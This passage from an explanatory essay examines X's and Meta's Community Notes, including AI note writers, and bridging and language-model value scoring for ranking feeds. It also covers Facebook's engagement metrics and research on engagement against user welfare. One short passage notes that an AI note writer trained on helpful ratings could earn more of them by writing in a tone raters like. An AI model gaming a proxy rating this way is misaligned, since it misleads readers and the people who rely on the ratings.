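The best outside evidence comes from Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

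Yet X published only 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. Posts reached AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI's notes tended to arrive later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Having fewer ratings made the volume requirement harder to meet. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher on average, 0.21 to 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been published was too small to be conclusive.

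X trains one version of Grok on what raters have found helpful. Like a survey score or a click, a helpful rating is a proxy, and a model can earn more of them by writing in a tone that raters like. The Oversight Board worries that AI writers trained on similar data could also make notes more uniform and crowd out minority views. Users still control which notes appear, as X promises, but X's software now selects many of the posts, drafts the wording and withdraws notes after a few bad ratings.

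### Meta's version

In 2025, Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with notes that run on a system it built from X's public algorithm. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, volunteers have a simpler choice of ratings, "helpful" or "not helpful", and must submit ten before their ratings count. A published note doesn't reduce a post's reach, whereas Meta could demote posts that its fact-checkers had rated false. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would not admit AI writers, although people may use AI to help draft a note.

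In September 2025 Meta said it was publishing about 6 percent of proposed notes. By the autumn of 2026 it was publishing an average of 240 notes a day. Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 of them from the month before the US midterm elections for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to check, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

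Meta says it labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did, but they seem to be different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0 percent of those on Instagram and 20.5 percent of those on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer and needs time. Outsiders can't examine the cause of the gap because Meta publishes only a page of recent helpful notes, although it had told the Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's.

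In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, where it will keep its fact-checkers until it is confident that notes work. The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, although the Board had advised leaving countries with repressive governments out of the first expansion until Meta could show that it protects volunteers' identities.

### Objections and replies

Bridging works least well on the most divisive claims. Poynter (2024) estimated that only about 13 percent of notes on X in the three days before the 2024 US election were about the election. The top-rated notes covered topics such as whether French has a word for "toes". The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Britain. Only one of the 1,060 posts they made at the height of the riots received a note.

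Defenders reply that the strict threshold stops either side from capturing the system, which was only meant to find limited areas of agreement. This is a fair account of the design, but it also means that a company that replaces fact-checkers with notes gives up corrections on exactly the subjects where the two sides reject each other's evidence.

A related problem is that the model uses a single scale, or dimension, which can capture only part of the disagreement in a country divided by religion, language and caste. Two majority groups that disagree about economics might both approve a note that demeans a minority, and the model would count their shared prejudice as bridging. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes X's explanation that it keeps one dimension "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as the data grow. Experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents a model with several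 scales.

Coordinated rating is a more direct threat. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a particular note as unhelpful. The note lost its published status after about a day. The campaign may not have been the cause, since ratings also shift on their own, but reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. Raters can also coordinate to get a note published. The worked example needed approval from only five critics, so a group could build up a history of rating like the other side and then use it to push through its own note. *Gaming Consensus*, a 2026 paper co-written by members of X's team, studies this feigned agreement and lists X's defences, which include software that looks for cliques of raters and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes gather more ratings.

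Making notes appear faster can weaken these defences. Laprevotte estimates that adding the proposed rule to X's current one would let five accounts working together to promote notes succeed 17.7 percent of the time, up from 4.0 percent. However, it would reduce the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4 percent to 5.6 percent.

Notes also depend on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. Fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes on X cite most often, so when Meta stops paying them, volunteers may have less to cite. AI writers need published sources as well. The Board heard broad support for using both notes and fact-checkers, such as by giving certified fact-checkers a faster route to publication. That would solve part of the speed problem, but it would also give some people's judgments extra weight, which Community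 Notes was designed to avoid.

### Bridging for whole feeds

In 2023 Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended bridging from notes to other uses, including the ranking of posts. A bridging ranker would favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, whereas an engagement formula adds up reactions regardless of who they come from.

One simple version multiplies the predicted approval in each group and takes the square root. Suppose the flood photograph has a 6 percent chance of a like from the mayor's supporters and the same from his critics, while the attack on him has a 1 percent chance from supporters and 15 percent from critics:

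| Post | Average approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6% | √(0.06 × 0.06) = 0.060 |
| Attack on the mayor | 8% | √(0.01 × 0.15) = 0.039 |

The average puts the attack first, and the bridging score puts the photograph first.

The good record of published notes doesn't show that bridging would work for ranking a feed. Community Notes raters are asked directly whether a note is helpful, and they often read a source before answering, whereas users may like a post only because its picture is pretty. X can also leave most notes unpublished, but a feed always has to rank some post first. A feed that ranked posts by bridging alone would favor pictures of pets and sunsets, and it would demote an accurate report that a mayor had ignored flood warnings as soon as his supporters disliked it. Combining bridging with other ranking signals would reduce this problem, but someone would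 have to choose how much weight bridging gets.

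## Ranking posts by chosen values instead of engagement

Bridging ranks a post by who approves of it. Another method uses a language model to estimate how strongly each post expresses a named value, such as caring or tradition, and then reorders the feed by those estimates. Researchers have tried this on mock and live feeds, mostly without the platforms' help.

### From a definition to a score

Ranking posts by a chosen value starts with a definition that two people would apply in the same way. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) aimed for a feed that would stir up less hostility between supporters of the two main US parties. The researchers took eight attitudes from political science, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. The original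 scales measure people, so the team had to decide what each attitude looks like in a post. For dislike of opponents, they chose two signs, name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post gets a 1 if it has neither sign, a 2 if it has one and a 3 if it has both. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely. The team then turned the same instructions into prompts for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In each prompt, they defined one attitude, listed its signs and asked for a rating with a reason. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. The model's totals put the posts in much the same order as the human totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

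GPT-4 did well overall but was weaker on some parts of the task. It matched the human rating of support for undemocratic practices for 72.5 percent of posts. But the humans had given 99 percent of the posts the lowest rating, so a model that always gave the lowest rating would have done far better. GPT-4's mistakes did little damage because the attitude was so rare in the sample, but they could matter a lot in a feed full of posts about a disputed election.

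Checks like this can also show that a score measures the wrong thing. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, planned to use a classifier for nuance but dropped it after finding that it mostly responded to comment length.

### Nineteen values and a set of sliders

While Jia's team scored posts for one broad aim, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, wanted a system that could handle many values, including conflicting ones. They used an inventory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged 19 basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for equality, share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

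GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives a post's text, images and links, along with definitions of all 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. It scores the post from 0 to 6 on each value, where 0 means that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. The team checked the scores against 4,562 posts from X, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a single human rater's scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is therefore about as good as one more rater, although an error of nearly a point is large on this scale.

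The reader then gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system computes

value score = Σ (reader's weight × post's score for that value)

Here are invented scores for the two flood posts, with weights for two readers:

| Value | Photograph | Attack on the mayor | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety of society | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

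For Ana, the photograph scores 4 and the attack 0.5. For Ben, the photograph scores 2 and the attack 4, so he sees the attack first. The model's analysis of the posts is the same for both users.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues sorted posts by this score alone and kept X's order only to break ties. They point out that engagement could enter as one more weight, which is probably how a company would do it:

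combined score = engagement score + λ × value score

With X's August weights, the attack scored 0.080 for engagement and the photograph 0.046. For Ana, any λ above about 0.01 puts the photograph first. A company could therefore announce that it ranks by users' values and set λ so low that hardly any posts change places.

#### Whether people can tell

The team tested the system on people's own X feeds. In the first study, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire to identify their most important values. In each of four rounds, they saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. One was in X's order, and the other ranked the same pool of about 270 posts by one of the person's top values. People correctly picked the feed that contained more of that value 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 90 percent for caring but 47 percent for interpersonal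 conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who moved several. Moving still more sliders caused no further clear drop. A blend of values is harder to see in 20 posts, and the pool may contain no posts about a chosen value, such as humility, for the weights to bring to the top.

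These studies measured whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they enjoyed it or benefited from it, and each person used the system only once. Some evidence suggests that the sliders captured people's values, since the weights they chose tended to match their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. The order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to X's. The two rankings agreed on about 53 percent of pairs of posts, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.06.

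### Turning hostility down, and up

Jia and colleagues tested whether reordering a feed changes how people feel about the other party's supporters. In March 2023 they showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans a mock site called PolitiFeed and asked most of them to read 60 real political posts, in an order that depended on their experimental group. Afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

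People whose feed ranked posts with high anti-democratic scores last were about 5 points less hostile than people whose feed ranked the most popular posts first. Replacing the worst posts had a similar effect. Covering them with warnings had less effect, and made people more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech. In a follow-up with 558 people, GPT-4's ratings worked as well as human ones, lowering hostility by 5.5 points. Neither study found a significant difference in time spent between the reordered feed and the popularity feed.

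But a plain chronological feed also lowered hostility by about 5 points, and a group that saw no feed was 8 points less hostile than the popularity group. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ranking political posts by popularity than for ranking them by the language model's scores. It also measured feelings within minutes of people viewing a feed of only political posts.

#### Ten days on X

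*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a way for researchers to test ranking methods on live feeds without the platform's cooperation. A browser extension captures posts as they arrive, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays them in the new order.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension on X during the 2024 US election campaign. They reported the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* later published as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model checked political posts for Jia's eight attitudes and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people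 and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's order. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
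| Anger reported afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

The effects went in opposite directions, which makes it more convincing that the posts caused the change. Their sizes are uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in surveys inside the feed and seem to have faded quickly.

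Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger test. Among people who saw more hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07 percent, compared with 0.52 percent in their control group, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for even a twofold difference.

### Five rankers on three platforms

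Stray and colleagues ran that larger test between September 2024 and February 2025, using an extension that changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit simultaneously. They invited other researchers to propose rankers, had expert judges pick three, and added two of their own. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group with unchanged feeds.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on partisan hostility |
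|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
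| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Averaged over all five, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points. The team compares this with the 2.1 points on X, but Piccardi's figure measures added warmth toward opponents, whereas part of the 1.5 points comes from people cooling toward their own party.

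The average result narrowly passed the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance. A study that tests ten main outcomes at that level, as this one did, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive unless it corrects for the number of tests. All five rankers moved hostility in the same direction, which is encouraging, but weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give, because the rankers share one control group. The results also don't show that lowering toxic posts made the difference, since the first two rankers' results were not statistically distinguishable.

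People's trust in others rose slightly. The study found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Add News, the ranker designed to improve people's knowledge of the news, didn't improve it.

#### Time spent, and how long the effect lasts

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) a day and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds). If X had already tuned its feed perfectly for time spent, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to raise it. A slightly less hostile feed therefore seems to have kept people on X a little longer than X's own ranking did. On Facebook, reducing hostility and keeping people longer did conflict, but only slightly.

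However, people in the treated groups reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both rankers replaced posts from accounts users had chosen with posts from unfamiliar ones. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker lowered hostility without a significant drop in reported experience, which makes it the most attractive of the five on this evidence.

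The final survey took place in January 2025, after three to four months or more of altered feeds. The reduction in hostility evidently doesn't depend on the feed being new. But the extension was still running, so the study didn't test whether people would stay less hostile after getting their old feeds back. Piccardi's team surveyed people the day after its study ended, and Jia's team did so within minutes, so the lasting effect of a temporary change remains unknown.

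A platform that adopted such a ranker for everyone might see larger effects. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on phones, and it couldn't change what authors chose to write. Stray and colleagues expect authors to become more constructive if that brings them readers. Authors might also learn to write in a style that the model scores as constructive, as authors on X learned to solicit replies. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey. The team found no sign that dropouts differed between groups, but people who keep a research extension for months may not resemble the average user.

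### Who chooses the values

Researchers chose the values in all of these field experiments, and their choices were more contestable than the word "prosocial" suggests. Because Jia's codebook counts emotion as a sign of hostility, a furious post about a real injustice scores worse than a calm one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be appropriate and that protest is part of politics. They recommend balancing several values, which requires someone to decide how much each one counts.

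A value ranker built on a language model also reflects choices made by the model's developer. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three models reorder YouTube recommendations for recorded viewing histories. When the prompt asked only for a good match to the viewer, the recommendations became more politically one-sided. For people who had watched conspiratorial or extreme videos, two of the models also moved more such videos up the list. Given the same prompt, the third did not, apparently because its developer had trained it to be cautious about partisan requests. Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material reduced the problem on all three models, and the lists still matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's own order did.

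Following those instructions requires judging which videos are extreme. The team's prompt for identifying such videos had a precision of 62 percent against human labels, so more than a third of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The human annotators often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.44.

#### Leaving it to the user

Sliders like those of Jahanbakhsh's team would let users make the choice themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that goes further and lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

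Commercial platforms offer more modest controls. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics drawn from their activity and lets them edit it. Instagram introduced the feature for Reels in October 2025 and brought it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). A user can ask for more posts about local politics, but that setting doesn't determine whether the flood photograph or the attack on the mayor ranks higher. Bluesky, a smaller network, gives users more control. They can subscribe to feeds that other people have built or build their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. Someone could create a feed that ranks posts by caring, and anyone who dislikes it could unsubscribe.

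Letting users choose the values addresses the complaint that a company is imposing its own, but it does less to reduce hostility between groups. People who enjoy attacks on the other side can choose to see more of them, and this affects the people around them too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from what is usual among users, so that nobody can filter out an opposing value completely. That would give the platform back some control. Many people will also never open the settings, so the defaults will determine most of what they see.

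Hutchinson (2026) reported in September, in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, that the Australian government was going ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in and chronological order the default. Meta and other companies reply that people say they prefer chronological feeds but then use them less. Even if that is true, lower use hurts the company but doesn't necessarily hurt the user.

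The evidence that chronological order reduces hostility is mixed. It did as well as value ranking on Jia's mock site, but a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarization. Chronological order is also biased toward whoever posts most often, so twenty posts from a busy commentator would push the flood photograph far down the feed.

### Whether ranking by values is steering

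Many people would object to a company reordering their feed to make them like their political opponents more. The change can be hard to detect. In Piccardi's study, 74 percent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Jia, who also worked on the study, told Northeastern University's news site that the team removed nothing because it was wary of concerns about censorship. Still, few people will read a post that sits hundreds of places down.

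Reordering posts by a value isn't steering if the platform declares its aim, but the same code and weights become deliberate steering if the platform hides it. But a declaration can be too vague to help. "We promote healthy conversation" would cover ranking insults lower, as well as angry posts about a mayor's handling of a flood. Users could judge the aim only if the company published its definition of the value, the prompt and the weight.

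The usual reply to the objection is that engagement ranking also has values built in. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in people's existing X feeds, and that values focused on the self outweighed social ones by 4.1 to 1.6 on their measure. No order is neutral, but this evidence is incomplete because the team did not compare the feeds with everything X could have shown. The feeds may be full of pleasure because people mostly post about pleasant things. Piccardi's data also complicate the claim that engagement ranking favours hostility. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones.

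If engagement ranking has values built in, a company can't avoid responsibility by keeping its current formula, but that doesn't justify any particular replacement. Objectors still have good reason to ask who controls the new formula, because Piccardi's extension made people colder toward their opponents about as effectively as it made them warmer. An owner who wanted a more divided public could use the same scores and reverse the sign of the weight.

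## How the pursuit of engagement changes a platform's values

A company with no wish to divide anyone can still end up running a divisive feed because of the way it earns its money. Facebook and YouTube live mainly on advertising, and in simplified form

advertising income = users × visits per user × posts seen per visit × adverts per post × price per advert

Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from selling users' attention to advertisers (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). A ranking change that cut visits by 1 percent and affected nothing else would have cost it roughly $860 million a year.

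A kinder feed can carry a cost of this kind. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users saw fewer adverts and spent less time on the platforms. (The rankers that Stray's team tested mostly moved or replaced posts, and their effects on time were small and went both ways.)

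Companies weigh lost engagement when they decide what to launch. In an internal plan for slowing the spread of reshared posts, Facebook promised to measure the effect on misinformation and inflammatory content, and also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A session is a visit to the app, and MSI is a measure of interaction explained below. The effect on growth metrics is much easier to measure, because every user in a test produces a count of sessions, while very few answer a survey. If a million people supply session counts and a thousand supply survey answers, the margin of error on the answers is about 32 times as wide, assuming the two measures vary equally from person to person. A company will therefore often know the engagement lost to a kinder feed more precisely than the benefit.

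Small decisions can also make a feed more hostile over time, even if nobody proposes doing so. Suppose a company tests twenty changes a year. Ten each raise sessions by 0.1 percent and hostility by 1 percent, and the other ten lower both by the same amounts. If the company launches only the changes that raise sessions, hostility grows by about 10 percent in a year.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

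The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 overhaul, because the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about it. Facebook's stated aim was to have people interact more with friends and family. Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

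The documents show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and personal posts, such as those about a dog's death, had been declining for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. Zuckerberg may have believed in the public aim, but Facebook also ordered the change for a reason it did not declare, so the change was partly deliberate steering.

#### How Facebook set the points

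Facebook built the new metric, called meaningful social interactions or MSI, in just over a month, according to an internal note described by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts the authors would write. The survey asked what people found meaningful, whereas the experiments showed what kept them posting. Facebook used both to set one scale:

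| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply, but the two accounts otherwise agree. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

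Suppose the flood photograph would get 60 likes, 6 hearts and 2 significant comments, all from the photographer's friends. If friends count in full, it scores 60 + 30 + 60 = 150 points. The attack on the mayor would get 15 likes, 20 angry faces and 12 significant comments. If these came from friends, it would score 15 + 100 + 360 = 475 points. The same responses would score about 238 if they came from members of one group and about 143 if they came from strangers, slightly less than the photograph.

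In this example, only the closeness multiplier favours the photograph, and the survey suggests that Facebook should have made it stronger. People had said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. Yet the points for type varied by a factor of 30, while the multipliers varied by a factor of little more than three, given the assumption about friends. The formula also gave 30 points to both "So sorry about your house" and "You people are all liars".

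#### What followed

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Comments fell more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note quoted by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but then the company would not have sacrificed any time on the feed itself.

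Facebook softened the change where it reduced usage. In April 2018 it found that relying on the MSI (meaningful social interactions) metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" with more video, although concern about passive video had been a public reason for the change.

The effects on users were mixed. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common in reshared posts. According to a memo that November, links that attracted more negative comments also got more clicks, a pattern found first for BuzzFeed and then for 13 other popular publishers and sites. Nieman Lab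 (2021) recalled a 2019 outside report, which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

Most of these findings are correlations. They show that angry posts did well under the new formula, but not how much angrier the formula made the feed. Facebook also had such problems before 2018. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes a 2016 internal presentation that found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups and attributed the groups' growth to Facebook's algorithms. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said some partisan divisions had been widening for decades before Facebook existed.

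### What Facebook reversed, and on what terms

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages, from five likes in 2017 to four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from that September. By 2019, data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. But a plan to give emojis different weights worldwide fell through at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the company had been cautious because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. Giving love and anger equal weight was also a judgment about them, though it was easier to defend.

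The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that "love" was used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and so had far more influence. Merrill and Oremus's weekly figures support this. At five points each, 11 billion hearts were worth 55 billion points and 429 million angry faces were worth about 2 billion, while likes added 63 billion. Anger therefore supplied under 2 percent of the points from these three buttons. But a ranker compares individual posts, and hearts on wedding pictures don't change the score of the post attacking the mayor, which got 100 of its 475 points from angry faces.

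After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. In the same overhaul, Facebook also made "love" and "sad" reactions worth two likes each and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the decline.

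Reshares proved harder to fix. The ranker gave extra credit, which Facebook called "downstream MSI", to posts likely to collect comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts reduced the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to all posts. She wrote in her notes that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

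In 2018 Facebook introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), a metric meant to capture how meaningful people's interactions were, to replace cruder measures of engagement. Two years later, employees had evidence that part of MSI rewarded falsehoods, and Zuckerberg was protecting the metric itself. A proxy easily replaces the goal it stands for, because teams report the proxy every week and have no way to report the goal directly.

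In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Election Law Blog, Facebook then began to favour political and health posts that users considered worth their time, and in late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board told staff to demote "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Facebook was thus willing to sacrifice engagement on political posts, but the reported motive for the drastic demotion was weariness with accusations of bias and censorship.

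High weights could also defeat Facebook's moderation. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Facebook's usual demotion cut a score in half, which would leave a billion-point post with 500 million points, still enough to put it at the top. Facebook had made some weights very large to get people to adopt new features. The multiplier for live video could reach 600 until the company capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

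### The "bad for the world" model

Facebook also tested a ranking change based on users' judgments of harm. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments, which engineers named "P(Bad for the World)", with P for probability. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. Engineers trained a model to predict users' answers and demoted the posts it predicted they would call bad.

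The model reduced the objectionable content people saw, but they opened Facebook less often. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version reduced objectionable content by less, but sessions and time spent held steady, and Facebook approved it.

In effect, Facebook was solving this problem:

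minimise exposure to "bad for the world" posts, subject to sessions not falling

Under that constraint, users get only the improvements that don't reduce visits. The value still matters, since the weaker model helped, but the platform has decided in advance to put visits first when the two conflict.

A drop in sessions can have several causes, though. Some people may have opened the app less because nothing made them angry enough to return. Others may have found the feed dull, or lacking posts they had good reason to want, such as grim news about a war. Facebook could have studied which explanation was right before choosing the weaker model, but nothing in the published account suggests that it did.

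A similar choice arose after the US election that November, when Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the site's safety teams, said that nobody had planned to make the change permanent.

### Why engagement misstates what people want

Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could go wrong by maximising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

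Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and takes the reflective side's preferences to be what the person really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in the time a post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective side still wants more.
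- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive side, which then goes straight on to the next post. The authors call this "moreishness".

While the reflective side is interested, each post is worth v − W on average, and this part of the visit lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts. After that the person would like to leave but stays for as long as each post hooks the impulsive side, on average another p ÷ (1 − p) posts, and each one wastes W. So

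posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the posts more moreish has these effects:

| p | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

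Each increase in p, the probability that a user keeps scrolling on impulse, leaves the user worse off, but all except the last would raise posts viewed in an A/B test. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only p changes, and that the feed that maximises engagement is worth exactly nothing to its user. If p rises any further, the user goes "cold turkey", which would baffle a company whose figures had been rising until then.

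Visits can also get longer because the posts are better. If p stays at 0 and better posts raise q to about 0.93, the user again views 14 posts, but the visit is worth 7. A company that sees only the 14 can't tell whether the visit was worth 7 or 1. A strong pull isn't always bad, either. If the posts with p = 0.5 were also better, with v at 1.7, a visit would be worth 6, more than the 5 with no pull. The company needs other information, such as survey answers, to tell these cases apart.

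The model assumes that people's reflective preferences should override their impulses, which is disputed. Someone who wishes they read less gossip may still enjoy it. The model also assumes that people correctly estimate what a visit is worth. Those who overestimate it will keep coming back to a feed that leaves them worse off, so the company won't see a drop in visits to warn it of the problem.

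### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which PNAS Nexus published in 2025. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each of 806 American users, without letting them see the feed, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

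The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers about the chronological tweets were spread:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | | −0.17 |
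| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

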